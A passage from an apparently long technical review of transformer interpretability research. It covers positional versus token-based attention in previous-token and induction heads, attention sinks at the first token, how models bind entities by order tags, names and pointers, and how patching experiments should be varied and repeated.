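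The evidence from larger models also doesn't separate position from identity. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, studied the task in three sizes of GPT-2 and in LLaMA-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5, the largest with 32 billion parameters. In all six, a small set of directions at each of two sites in the network controlled the answer, and a linear map connecting the two sites transferred between model families. But the paired prompts differed only in which name was repeated. Like Wang and colleagues' role exchange, this change inverts position and identity together, so the shared directions could carry either signal or both.

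Mueller and colleagues' benchmark includes newer Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, but they looked for the position and token variables only in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues briefly examined GPT-2 medium and found that some of the heads that directly affect its output don't attend to either name, so the same division into groups may not apply even there. None of these experiments repeats the six conditions in another model. The swap combined with the role exchange would be the most useful condition to repeat, because it inverts the token signal while keeping the position signal.

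## What do repeated moves show about previous-token, induction and first-token attention?

The swap in GPT-2's indirect-object task compared only two arrangements of the names. Moving a token through many places and recording the attention score at each one gives a curve whose shape can distinguish the kinds of position. Researchers have measured such curves, or at least a few points on them, for attention to the previous token, to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token, and to the start of the text.

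### Why one move isn't enough

*The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* describes an attention head in the first layer of a two-layer model with no MLP layers. When the model received only position vectors, this head gave a weight of about 0.59 to the token two places back, 0.28 to the previous token and 0.10 to the token three places back.

Only position can explain these weights, but it takes the whole series of moves to see that they peak when the token is two places back. Single comparisons would be misleading. Moving the token from three places back to one nearly triples the weight, which looks like a preference for nearby tokens, but moving it from two places back to one halves the weight, which looks like a preference for more distant ones.

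One curve still can't separate absolute position from relative distance, because each step changes both. To separate them, the researcher can repeat the series with the attending token further along:

| What the score depends on | Curve as a token moves through the text | Same curve with the attending token five places later |
|---|---|---|
| Token identity | Flat | Flat |
| Absolute position | Peak at one place | Peak at the same place |
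| Relative distance | Peak at one distance | Peak five places later |
| Order slot | Steps where the token passes a comparable token | Steps at the same comparable tokens |

These are idealized curves for attention scores, not attention weights.

### Previous-token heads

The same two-layer model has a head that attends mostly to the previous token. *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* gave the model sequences of random tokens in three versions: with position vectors only, with token vectors only, and with both. For an attending token eight places after the start marker, the head's weights were:

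| Input | Start marker | Two places back | Previous token | Current token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position vectors only | almost none | almost none | almost all | almost none |
| Token vectors only | almost all | almost none | almost none | almost none |
| Both | large share | about 0.07 | large share | about 0.07 |

This head therefore attends to the previous token because of its position and to the start marker because of its token identity, so the head is not purely positional.

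Adding the token vectors also flattens the peak at the previous token. A likely reason is that most transformers normalize each vector to a standard size before it reaches a head, so adding a token vector shrinks the position part. If the two vectors are unrelated and equally long, the position part shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ in both the query and the key, which halves the position-to-position term of the score. In the look-back-two head, halving the scores would reduce the ratio between the two largest weights from 2.1 to about 1.5. A run on position vectors alone probably exaggerates how sharply position determines attention in ordinary text.

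The curve also breaks at the start of the text, where the position vectors don't direct the previous-token head from the second token back to the first. When the text began with token A followed by token B, the model gave B a probability of only 0.0000072 after A appeared again. With a start marker before the first A, the probability averaged 0.055. The model probably always had a start marker in training, so this failure may reflect an unfamiliar input more than the head's normal behaviour.

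In 69 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, the average attention weight is higher on the previous token than at any other distance, but the strength of this preference varies widely. Head 3.3 gives the previous token about twice as much weight as all other tokens combined, and head 4.11 gives it about a hundred times as much as all the others combined.

Averaging the model's learned position vectors in groups of ten, so that ten neighbouring positions share one vector, hardly changes the attention of heads 2.2, 3.3 and 4.11. This suggests that these heads don't work by comparing those vectors. The model can also still continue a repeated phrase correctly, and its performance starts to break down only with groups of 50 or 100.

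The exact distances come from the causal mask. Heads in the first layers spread their attention over all the earlier text, which produces information about how far along each token is. Preventing every fifth token from attending to the one before it in layers 0 to 3 disrupts head 4.11's attention pattern, even with all the position vectors intact.

Head 2.2 uses this trace in two steps. Its scores rise towards later positions, and the causal mask removes everything after the current token. The head also gives a lower score to tokens that match the current one, which rules out the current token. The previous token then has the highest remaining score.

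Suppose that the score rises by 1 per place and a match lowers it by 3. For an attending token at position 5:

| Token at position 4 | Score at 3 | Score at 4 | Score at 5 | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different from the current token | 3 | 4 | 2 | Position 4 |
| Same as the current token | 3 | 1 | 2 | Position 3 |

A previous-token head that also depends on whether the previous token matches the current one will look entirely positional if a researcher moves only tokens that differ from the current one. Placing a copy of the current token just before it would reveal this dependence. Head 4.11 in GPT-2 has a related weakness, since it has difficulty finding the previous token when two identical tokens are adjacent.

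Head 4.11 seems to combine the output of the earlier previous-token heads. Averaging the residual stream's position information in groups of ten badly damages head 2.2 when done just before layer 2, but has little effect on head 4.11 when done just before layer 4.

The attention of head 4.11 also affects the output. In a prompt that repeats a phrase about a ninja turtle, GPT-2 gives "turtle" a probability of 99% after the second "ninja". Changing the head's attention so that it marks "pirate" as the word after "ninja", and doubling the head's contribution, lowers "turtle" to 26% and raises "pirate" to 65%. The doubling makes it hard to tell how much the head contributes at its normal strength. Much of the evidence also consists of attention maps for individual prompts, which are better evidence that the mechanism exists than of how large its effect is.

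### Positional kernels

In a model with added position vectors, one can calculate a curve like this without moving any tokens. Suppose that a head's key at place $i$ is the sum of a content part $e_i$ and a part $p_i$ that depends only on the place. For a query $q$, the attention weight is then

$$a_i = \frac{\kappa_i c_i}{\sum_j \kappa_j c_j} \qquad \kappa_i = \frac{e^{q\cdot p_i/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_j e^{q\cdot p_j/\sqrt{d}}} \qquad c_i = e^{q\cdot e_i/\sqrt{d}}$$

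The values $\kappa_i$ form the positional kernel, which is the set of weights the head would give if the content part were the same everywhere. Suppose the kernel is 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the content factors are 1, 1 and 4. The products are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.8, and dividing by their sum gives weights of 0.31, 0.19 and 0.50, so the third token gets the most attention despite having the smallest kernel value.

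Most of GPT-2's kernels peak sharply over the last few tokens, decay slowly with distance, or are spread nearly evenly. The effective token count, $1/\sum_i \kappa_i^2$, summarizes the spread and equals $m$ for a kernel spread evenly over $m$ tokens. It is about 2.3 for the position-only weights of the look-back-two head.

In the indirect-object task, the kernels of heads 0.1 and 0.10, which detect the repeated name, favour nearby copies. Head 0.5 also attends to repeated tokens, but its kernel hardly favours any distance. If these kernels affect the answer, moving the two occurrences of the name further apart should weaken the signal from heads 0.1 and 0.10 more than the signal from head 0.5.

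The decomposition is nearly exact in GPT-2's first layer, apart from normalization. In later layers, one can estimate $p_i$ by averaging the keys at each token position over about 500 samples of text. This assumes that the average content is the same at every token position, but that assumption fails in at least two cases. The start of the text attracts unusual amounts of attention, so the calculation must leave out the first few tokens. Later layers can also track positions such as "third sentence", which fall at different token positions in different texts.

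RoPE gives the score no separate position term, so no single kernel holds for all keys. A kernel can still be estimated if it happens to vary little between keys.

A kernel estimated from ordinary text also predicts what would happen if a token moved. Moving tokens tests that prediction, which could be wrong because the averaging can mix the effect of a position with the effect of the tokens that are common there.

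### One moving pair and one fixed pair

GPT-2's induction heads 5.0, 5.1 and 5.5 have nearly even kernels, which suggests that distance matters little to them. The sliding-pair experiment in *'Recency bias' in an induction head* directly tests whether distance matters in a two-layer model. It keeps one pair of tokens (A then B) in place and moves another (A then C) through random tokens towards a final A, in seven placements.

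When the second A was 5 to 8 places before the final A, B and C had roughly equal probabilities. At 4 places or fewer, the probability of C rose significantly while that of B stayed about the same. Comparing only 8 places with 5 would therefore have shown almost no effect, and comparing only 8 with 2 would have shown a clear effect but not where it began.

The flat part of the curve indicates that coming after B is not enough to favour C. C came later in every placement, so its probability would otherwise have been higher throughout. But the final A never moved, so each step changed both the second pair's absolute position and its distance from the end. Repeating the series with more random tokens at the front would separate the two effects.

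At the greatest distance in the series, the second A comes directly after B, and at the smallest, C comes directly before the final A. Either arrangement could affect the answer through heads that attend to the previous token. C's probability already rises two placements before the last one, so the final arrangement can't be the only cause of the rise.

The upward trend in attention on random text, discussed earlier under averaging, also persists after setting almost any seven of the eight first-layer heads to zero. Head 0.7 fits the averaging explanation less well because it attends strongly to the current token.

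### Causal scrubbing of induction heads

A simple account of induction combines a positional head with a symbolic one. A previous-token head copies the identity of token A to the token after it, B. When A appears again, an induction head matches the new A with the copied identity, attends to B and raises B's probability.

Causal scrubbing tests such accounts by replacing every activation that the account treats as irrelevant with one from an unrelated text. If the account is right, the model's performance should stay the same. An experiment on another two-layer model, with eight heads per layer, used natural text and scored predictions after tokens where induction tends to help. The model's loss, a measure of prediction error, was 0.160 normally and 0.213 when the induction heads read an unrelated text. The percentages below show how much of that 0.053 difference each account recovered:

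| What the account keeps | Query | Key | Value vector | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current token for queries and value vectors, previous-token head for keys | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also the effect of the other first-layer heads under typical attention | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also the last three tokens for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also the actual attention of the previous-token head and of heads that find copies of the current token | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |

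The simple account recovered only about a third of the difference. Besides matching one token, the induction heads used the two tokens before it, so an earlier passage that shares more of the current context may attract more attention. In the sliding-pair experiment, both pairs had random neighbours and matched the final A equally well. The experiment's curve may therefore look different in natural text, where a distant pair can match the context better than a nearby one.

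The key column also tests how much the previous-token head depends on position. In the third row, the first-layer attention patterns came from an unrelated text, which would make no difference if those heads attended to tokens at fixed distances. Giving the relevant heads their actual patterns raised the recovery from 91% to 97%.

Some of the exceptions depend on particular tokens. In "I've", the model splits the apostrophe into two tokens, and "ve" partly skips them to attend to "I". The head also behaves unusually after "a" or "an", and a full stop attends more to itself than other tokens do. A rule that only sorted places into typical and atypical ones raised the key recovery from 91% to 94%. The head's attention is therefore mostly positional, but a researcher who moved only ordinary words would miss these exceptions.

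### Replacing the opening tokens

First-token attention, often called an attention sink, is the best-known case of heavy attention to a fixed position. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) noticed it in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* while trying to run models on very long texts. To save memory, they kept only the key and value vectors of the most recent tokens. Performance collapsed as soon as they discarded those of the opening tokens.

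They then asked whether the model needed the opening tokens for their meaning or for their position, and replaced the first four with line breaks. The table shows perplexity, a measure of prediction error, for Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens:

| Tokens kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 1,024 most recent | 5158.07 |
| First four and 1,020 most recent | 5.40 |
| Four line breaks at the start and 1,020 most recent | 5.60 |

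Xiao and colleagues concluded that absolute position mattered more than meaning. Their result shows that the original words are not needed. But they covered only two of the four cases in a full test, because they changed the tokens at the start without moving any. A line break is also not a neutral replacement. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which line breaks and full stops attracted heavy attention elsewhere in a text.

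Varying how many opening tokens the model keeps reveals a difference that this comparison hides. Each cell shows perplexity, with the total number of tokens held constant for each model:

| Opening tokens kept | Llama-2-7B | MPT-7B | Falcon-7B | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3359.95 | 460.29 | 17.90 | 21.62 |
| 1 | 11.88 | 14.99 | 12.12 | 11.95 |
| 2 | 10.51 | 15.00 | 12.12 | 12.09 |
| 4 | 9.59 | 14.99 | 12.12 | 12.09 |
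| 8 | 9.54 | 14.98 | 12.12 | 12.02 |

One opening token is enough for three of the models, while Llama-2-7B keeps improving until it has about four. If the table had only its first and fourth rows, all four models would seem to depend on the opening in the same way.

Gu and colleagues addressed the choice of replacement by filling whole texts with random tokens. They measured the share of heads whose average weight on the first token exceeded 0.3, using texts of 64 tokens:

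| Model | Natural text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77.00% | 70.29% | 62.28% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.49% | 75.21% | 0.00% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.47% | 90.13% | 0.00% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99.02% | 91.23% | 0.00% |

Heavy attention to the first token persists in random text, so it doesn't require a particular token there. It disappears in the Mistral and LLaMA models when every token is the same. These models use RoPE, which doesn't rotate value vectors, so identical tokens have identical value vectors, and any weighted average of them is the same vector. Every token then has the same residual stream as the first. GPT2-XL adds a different position vector at each place, so its first token still differs from the rest.

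### Moving the start marker

Many models receive a special start marker before the text. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* separated the marker from its usual place by exchanging it with the 16th token. The measure is again the share of heads with an average weight above 0.3:

| Model | First place, before | First place, after | 16th place, before | 16th place, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 93% | 92% | 0% | 76% |
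| Llama-3.2-3B | 99% | 89% | 0% | 43% |
| Mistral-7B | 98% | 17% | 0% | 64% |

In the Llama models, the first position kept most of its attention when it held an ordinary token, but the marker also attracted attention in its new position. In Mistral-7B, most of the attention moved with the marker. First-token attention is therefore much more accurately described as positional in the Llama models than in Mistral-7B.

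A head can exceed the threshold at both the marker and the first position, so the two shares can add up to more than 100%. In Llama-2-7B, they add up to 168% after the exchange, so on average at least 68% of the heads exceeded the threshold at both. A researcher who checked only the marker would conclude that attention follows identity, while one who checked only the first position would conclude that it follows position.

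*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) repeated this kind of test at several positions, replacing one token at a time with an end-of-text marker. The marker's position attracted the most attention in 88 to 95% of evaluations in a standard model, and in 71 to 99% in a model with gated attention. Without a marker, attention still gathered at the first position.

A series like this needs a correction for the causal mask. In a text of 64 tokens, all 64 can attend to the first, but only 8 can attend to the 57th. The total attention each position receives would therefore fall towards the end even if every position received the same average attention from the tokens able to attend to it. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* corrected for this by dividing each total by the number of tokens that could attend to the position. It also excluded positions near the end, where the average would cover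 only a few tokens.

### What makes the first place special

The first token has a different position index from the others and can attend only to itself, so each head's contribution there comes only from that token's value vector.

In the RoPE models, this second property seems to matter more. As noted in the discussion of position indices, changing the rotation of the first key had little effect. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* then forced the 16th token to attend only to itself in every layer, using texts without a start marker. The share of heads that attended heavily to the 16th token rose from almost zero to 84% in Llama-2-7B, 74% in Llama-3.2-3B, 51% in Qwen2-7B and 47% in Pythia-1B. In Mistral-7B it rose only from 4% to 15%. Tests at the 8th and 32nd positions showed similar trends.

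This edit leaves every token in place but gives one at an ordinary position a property of the first token, which is that it hasn't taken in information from any other token. The result suggests that in these models, heads described as attending to the first position often attend to a token with this property. Both descriptions fit normal text, because only the first token has the property there.

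GPT-2 is different. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, ran ten conditions on 300 texts of 40 tokens each, covering ordinary language, mathematics and code. The numbers below are the average weight that tokens in the second half of the text gave to the first token, across all heads in layers 4 to 11:

| Edit | Weight on the first token |
|---|---|
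| None | 0.563 |
| First token's own vector set to zero | 0.561 |
| First position vector replaced with the second | 0.017 |
| Processed position signals exchanged between the first two places | 0.035 |
| All position vectors removed | 0.099 |

If the later tokens spread their attention evenly, the first token would receive an average weight of 0.034. Removing the first token's identity barely changed its weight, but giving it the second position vector reduced its weight to less than an even share. Exchanging the position signals also removed the first token's advantage, but only if the signals exchanged were the versions transformed by the first MLP layer. Exchanging the raw position vectors at that stage left the weight at 0.557.

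With no position vectors, the first token still received about three times an even share of attention, possibly because of the causal mask. Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that for each part of GPT-2's mechanism, some other model lacks that part but still attends heavily to the first token. The same pattern can therefore have different causes in different models, so moving tokens in one model can't establish the mechanism in the others.

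### How training chooses the place

Gu and colleagues trained small models from scratch to see what determines which position gets heavy attention. When they put the same fixed token in the second or third position of every training text, the models attended heavily to that token and not to the first. When they randomized the first two tokens, 14% of heads attended heavily to the second position and 2% to the first. When they randomized only the first token, 27% of heads attended heavily to the first position, compared with 18% under normal training.

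Changing the positional encoding affected the strength of the effect but didn't remove it. The share of heads ranged from 18% with RoPE to 36% with a relative encoding, and was 20% in a model with no positional encoding.

A start marker can make the model depend on token identity. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, trained models of about 120 million parameters with and without a marker fixed in the first place, then tested both kinds with and without one:

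| Marker fixed first in training | Marker in the test | Heads attending heavily to the first place | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 65.10% | 2.69 |
| No | No | 65.15% | 2.70 |
| Yes | Yes | 90.84% | 2.69 |
| Yes | No | 0.05% | 7.56 |

The first model attended to the start regardless of the token there, while the second did so only when the start marker was present. Both would produce similar attention maps on their normal inputs. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) notes that models without a start marker also attend to the first token, so at least one cause of this attention must not depend on the marker's learned vector.

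### Attention with little content

A head can attend heavily to the first token and still copy little from it. Gu and colleagues found that in LLaMA3-8B, the first token's value vectors have much smaller norms than those of other tokens. Barbero and colleagues found the same in the Gemma 7B apostrophe head mentioned earlier. When no apostrophe comes just before the current token, this head attends to the start marker, whose value vector has the smallest norm, so the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

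The first token can still have a large effect on the output by taking weight away from the others. In a typical prompt for Llama 3.1 405B, almost 80% of the attention goes to the start marker. If a head gives the marker a weight of 0.8, deleting the marker multiplies the other weights by five, so the head copies five times as much from every other token. A large drop in performance after deleting the first token is therefore weak evidence that the model needed that token's content.

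Gu and colleagues tested this by training a model in which every head had an extra learned key with a value vector of zero, so the key could receive attention but pass on no information. In this model, 73% of heads attended heavily to the extra key and none to the first token. In the standard model, 18% attended heavily to the first token. The losses were almost the same, at 3.72 and 3.73. When the extra key had a sufficiently long value vector instead, heavy attention returned to the first token.

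## Do models find facts about an entity by its place or by its name?

To answer "Alice likes red. Bob likes blue. What does Bob like?", a language model has to connect "Bob" with "blue", which researchers call entity binding. At least three methods give the right answer. The model could use the order slot, returning the second colour because Bob is the second person. It could use the name, by finding the colour whose vector contains information about "Bob" from earlier in the sentence. Or it could use a binding tag, an internal mark that the vectors at "Bob" and "blue" share and that differs from the mark at "Alice" and "red".

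In the list of 256 people and their favourite colours, attention became more positional as the question moved towards the end. This suggests that models don't always use the same method, but attention weights can't show which method produces the answer.

### Exchanging stored names and countries

The question goes back to *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023). Its main experiments gave LLaMA-30b prompts which say, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, then ask which city one of them lives in.

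In the first experiment, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the vectors at one word, in every layer, with vectors from a prompt about other people and countries. They kept the vectors at the later words of the context fixed. For example, vectors from "Italy" in a sentence about Carol might replace those at "France" in a sentence about Alice. If a country's vectors are linked to a resident by name, the new ones still point to Carol, and the model can't give Alice's location. If the link is an order slot or a tag, the model should place Alice in Rome. The results matched the second prediction, as the model assigned the new country to the first person and still answered correctly for the other.

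The second experiment changed the position indices that RoPE uses and left the stored vectors alone. Feng and Steinhardt gradually changed the indices of the two names until they had swapped, then did the same with the countries. If the model used these indices to link names to countries, a full swap would have reversed the answers. Swapping the names' indices hardly changed the log-probabilities, and swapping the countries' indices changed them a little. The second change favoured whichever country had the later position, regardless of whom the question was about, so Feng and Steinhardt treat it as a general bias towards later items.

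The third experiment edited the tags directly. Averaging over 500 samples, they computed the difference between the vectors at the second country and those at the first:

$$\Delta = \text{mean}(z_{\text{second}}) - \text{mean}(z_{\text{first}})$$

The countries themselves average out, which leaves the difference between the two tags. Adding $\Delta$ to the first country's vectors and subtracting it from the second's should therefore exchange the tags but not the countries. They edited the names in the same way. The table shows how often the model's answer matched the original text, after a correction for its general preference for some answers:

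| Tags exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Names | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Countries, random direction of equal length | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Names, random direction of equal length | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Swapping both sets of tags restores the right answers, so the model must be comparing the tag at the name with the tag at the country. The tags also work across tasks. With three pairs of people and countries, accuracy was 0.80 with tags from a task about people's favourite foods, 0.88 with the country task's own tags, and 0.31 with random vectors.

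### What the tag contains

These results don't rule out the order slot. $\Delta$ is by construction the difference between a second item and a first one, and the sliding experiment changed the position indices only after the model had computed the vectors. If the vector for "Bob" already contains a mark for "second", giving it Alice's index won't remove the mark. The experiment shows only that binding doesn't depend on the position index at the time of the lookup.

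*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found a small set of directions that mainly encode the order of the entities and attributes, and reported that editing them changes which attribute the model retrieves. The tag and the order slot may therefore be largely the same.

Models don't use tags for every task. Feng and Steinhardt gave another model, Tulu-13b, a review to classify, with the options listed first. One prompt labelled "Negative" as C and "Positive" as A, and the other reversed the labels. Copying the vectors at the ends of the option words from one prompt into the other was enough to switch the model's answer. The option words and their order were the same in both prompts, so copying a tag based on order would have had no effect, and the vectors must have contained the label itself.

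### Four possible answers

With two people, an order slot is easy to represent. Feng and Steinhardt also found that the model confuses tags whose vectors are close together, which could become a problem in a longer list. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 groups with pairs of prompts like these:

- Recipient: Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
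- Donor: Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

They copied the residual stream at the last token from the donor run into the recipient run, at the last layer before the model retrieves its answer. Each method then predicts a different drink or food:

| What the copied vector contains | What the model looks up in the recipient | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The order slot "second" | What the second person loves | jam |
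| The name "Ann" | What Ann loves | ale |
| A pointer to the word "pie" | The word "pie" | pie |
| Nothing that matters here | What Tim loves | tea |

A model needs the pointer because of the causal mask. In "Tim loves tea", the vector at "tea" can hold information about "Tim", so a model can answer "What does Tim love?" by looking for a word whose vector holds that information. It can't answer "Who loves tea?" this way, because "Tim" comes first and its vector can't hold information about "tea". But the vector at "tea" can store a pointer back to "Tim", which the model can retrieve when it reads "tea" again in the question.

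Because "pie" is also the donor's own answer, the patch might have copied a finished answer instead of a pointer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues checked this by replacing "pie" in the donor with "cod", a word missing from the recipient. After the same patch, the model didn't answer "cod", but it did when they patched one layer later. The earlier vector therefore contained a pointer that matched nothing in the recipient, while the later one contained the answer.

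### The start, middle and end of a list

In Gemma 2 2B with 20 groups, the order slot almost completely determined the answer when it pointed to the first or last group. When it pointed to a middle group, it explained only about 20% of answers. Many of the other answers came from groups near the predicted one, which suggests that the model represented position approximately. Counting only exact matches therefore understates how much order matters.

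How much the model relied on the other two methods, the pointer and names, depended on where the answer stood within its group. In "John performed rock music on the piano", it relied more on the pointer to retrieve "John", more on names to retrieve "piano", and on both to retrieve "rock".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarized these effects in a formula for the score of group $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{order}}\,g(i-i_{\text{order}}) + w_{\text{name}}\,[i=i_{\text{name}}] + w_{\text{pointer}}\,[i=i_{\text{pointer}}]$$

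Each bracket is 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The function $g$ is a bell curve centred on the group that the order slot points to, and its width depends on where that group is in the list. The weights for the name and pointer also depend on the place they point to.

The table shows how closely versions of this formula matched the models' answer probabilities on a task about musicians, where 1 is a perfect match. The three numbers are for answers at the start, middle and end of a group:

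| Version | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| All three methods | 0.95 / 0.96 / 0.94 | 0.94 / 0.92 / 0.92 |
| Without order | 0.67 / 0.68 / 0.67 | 0.62 / 0.66 / 0.66 |
| Without names | 0.94 / 0.91 / 0.75 | 0.93 / 0.85 / 0.78 |
| Without pointers | 0.69 / 0.87 / 0.92 | 0.86 / 0.90 / 0.90 |
| Approximate order only | 0.69 / 0.84 / 0.74 | 0.86 / 0.84 / 0.78 |
| Exact order only | 0.42 / 0.46 / 0.45 | 0.56 / 0.55 / 0.53 |
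| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 / 0.57 / 0.49 | 0.55 / 0.58 / 0.54 |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that exact order does no better overall than equal probabilities. The comparison is harsh because a formula that puts all its probability on one group scores badly whenever the model spreads its answers. Approximate order does much better on its own, especially in Qwen2.5 7B. The results are strong evidence against an exact count of places but not against the use of order. The formula was also fitted to averages of 150 patches for each combination of places, so a score of 0.95 doesn't mean it predicts 95% of individual answers.

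Nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, showed the same general pattern. In the Qwen family, the order slot had more influence in larger models.

### Longer lists and longer texts

Gur-Arieh and colleagues varied the number of groups from 3 to 20 in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B. The order slot worked well at both ends of the list at every length, but it had less influence in the middle as they added groups. Adding groups also makes the text longer, so they padded the shorter lists with filler sentences to match the 20-group list's length. The pattern hardly changed, so the number of groups mattered more than the number of tokens.

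In Gemma 2 2B, adding up to 500 tokens of filler between groups reduced the influence of names and spread answers further around the place that the order slot pointed to. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the order slot was almost useless in the first half of the list, except for the first group.

A likely reason for the weak middle is that the model's vectors for neighbouring places are too similar there. A simple classifier easily identified the first and last groups from the vectors but often confused the middle ones. This fits Feng and Steinhardt's finding about tags that are close together.

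Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, repeated the order test with ten groups in Gemma 2 2B. They patched pairs of prompts in both directions and checked whether the answers matched the order slot each time. Only 24% of pairs passed. They then searched for a set of prompts in which nearly every pair passed. The set they found consisted mainly of questions about the first three groups and the last, and it left out most questions about the fourth to ninth. The replication is useful but not independent, because Atticus Geiger co-wrote both papers.

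### Order and name inside one head

Patching the residual stream doesn't show whether a single attention head uses both order and name. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B lists of nine objects in labelled boxes, such as "the jam is in box Z", and selected nine heads that attended to the correct box at least 30% of the time.

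For each head, they averaged the products of query and key coordinates over boxes whose order matched the question, then subtracted the same average for boxes whose order didn't match. The difference isolates the directions in which queries and keys match by order. They found the directions for names in a similar way, by comparing the box of the object in the question with the box of an object in an altered question. Order usually took up two or three dimensions, and names took up nine or ten.

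Lee and colleagues then swapped only these parts of the keys between the correct box and another one. Swapping either the order part or the name part alone moved some of the attention to the other box. Swapping both moved most of it, while swapping random directions had almost no effect. These heads are therefore partly positional and partly symbolic. The experiment measured attention, so it doesn't show how much each part contributes to the answer.

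### What characters in a story believe

Order tags also appear when models read stories. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-70B short stories and asked what a character believes a container holds. In one example, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. They propose that the model first uses the order tags of the character and the container to find the drink's order tag, then uses that tag to find the word for the drink.

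To test the second step, they used a donor story with the characters and containers in the reverse order and with new drinks. The correct answer was "coffee" in the recipient and "tea" in the donor. Copying the vector at the last token could produce three answers:

| What the copied vector contains | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| The order tag "first" | beer |
| The character's name | coffee |
| The finished answer | tea |

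Patching at layers 34 to 52 consistently produced "beer", which isn't the right answer to either prompt. This is strong evidence for an order tag, because copying the donor's answer would have given "tea" and a patch with no effect would have left "coffee". Patching after layer 56 produced "tea" in all 80 cases.

However, each story had only two characters, and the list experiments found that order is most reliable at the ends of a list, so a story with ten characters might give a different result. The facts in these stories also never change. When facts do change, such as when someone moves an object between boxes, *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) found that models tend to collect the relevant information when asked, without keeping a running record of every box.

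Prakash and colleagues also studied stories that state whether one character can see another's actions. They took vectors from a story where the character could see the actions and copied them into a story where the character could not. Between layers 24 and 31, the answer changed when they copied the vectors at both the sentence about seeing and the question, but not when they copied the vectors at only one of them. If the model finds information by matching two tags, replacing one of them can break the match, so a null result from a single patch doesn't show that the tag is absent.

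### Removing information or redirecting it

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also ran experiments that only removed information. In layers 11 to 16 of Gemma 2 2B, they blocked attention from the last token to the object named in the question. Accuracy fell from 98% to 37%, and to 8% when they also blocked attention to the token after the object. The model therefore depends on information from those tokens, but accuracy would fall whether it looked up an order slot, a name or a pointer. The paired prompts can distinguish these three methods because each leads to a different answer.

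Removal is more informative when the methods predict different drops in accuracy. The question already contains the name, but a pointer has to come from the earlier list. When the answer came first in its group, blocking attention from the word in the question to its earlier occurrence and the token after it reduced accuracy to 6%. When the answer came last, blocking that word's attention to every entity in the list left accuracy at 90%. We would expect this if the model uses pointers in the first case and names in the second.

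Using unfamiliar names in the donor can also bias the result. When the copied name or pointer referred to something absent from the recipient, the model used the order slot alone. A donor with random names therefore measures the effect of order without competition from the name or pointer, and this effect may be larger than normal. The same caution applies to the GPT-2 name experiment, which also used random-name donors.

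The text must also contain enough candidates for each method to give a different answer. Three methods and the possibility of no effect require at least four candidates, but a sentence with two names has only two. Even with four distinct answers, the test must cover enough places. If Gur-Arieh and colleagues had patched only in the first and last order slots, they would have concluded that the model finds facts almost entirely by order.

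## How should an intervention be repeated, and how many repetitions are enough?

Running the same intervention twice on the same input adds no evidence. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, describes a trained network as deterministic, meaning that a given input and intervention always produce the same activations and outputs. A researcher who swaps "Ann" and "Bob" in one sentence a thousand times gets the same number each time. The standard deviation of zero is not evidence of precision, because she has tested only one sentence.

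### What to vary

A repetition is informative if some rival explanation predicts a different result. The example in the table is the claim that a head at "waved" attends to the position "Bob" occupies.

| What varies | Example | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Names | Use "Eve" and "Tom" instead | The effect depends on particular tokens |
| Templates | Change the sentence around the names | The head responds to a neighbouring word, such as "and" |
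| Positions | Add a prefix, or filler of several lengths | The effect exists only at one place or distance |
| Donor prompts | Patch from many reordered sentences | The patch carries something peculiar to one donor |
| Direction of patching | Patch from the original run into the reordered one as well | Another head can take over, which hides the effect in one direction |
| Heads | Patch other heads at the same token | Any patch there would change the output |
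| Models | Repeat in a model with another positional encoding | The mechanism belongs to one model family |
| Training seeds | Retrain with different random starting weights | The mechanism is an accident of one training run |

Patching in only one direction can make a head that matters look as if it has no influence. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, put activations from an altered prompt into a run on the original prompt, and note that several common methods do the opposite. If either of two heads is enough to produce the right answer, damaging one with activations from the altered prompt changes nothing, because the other still works, but restoring one in a run on the altered prompt brings the answer back. If the model needs both heads, damaging one removes the answer and restoring one has no effect.

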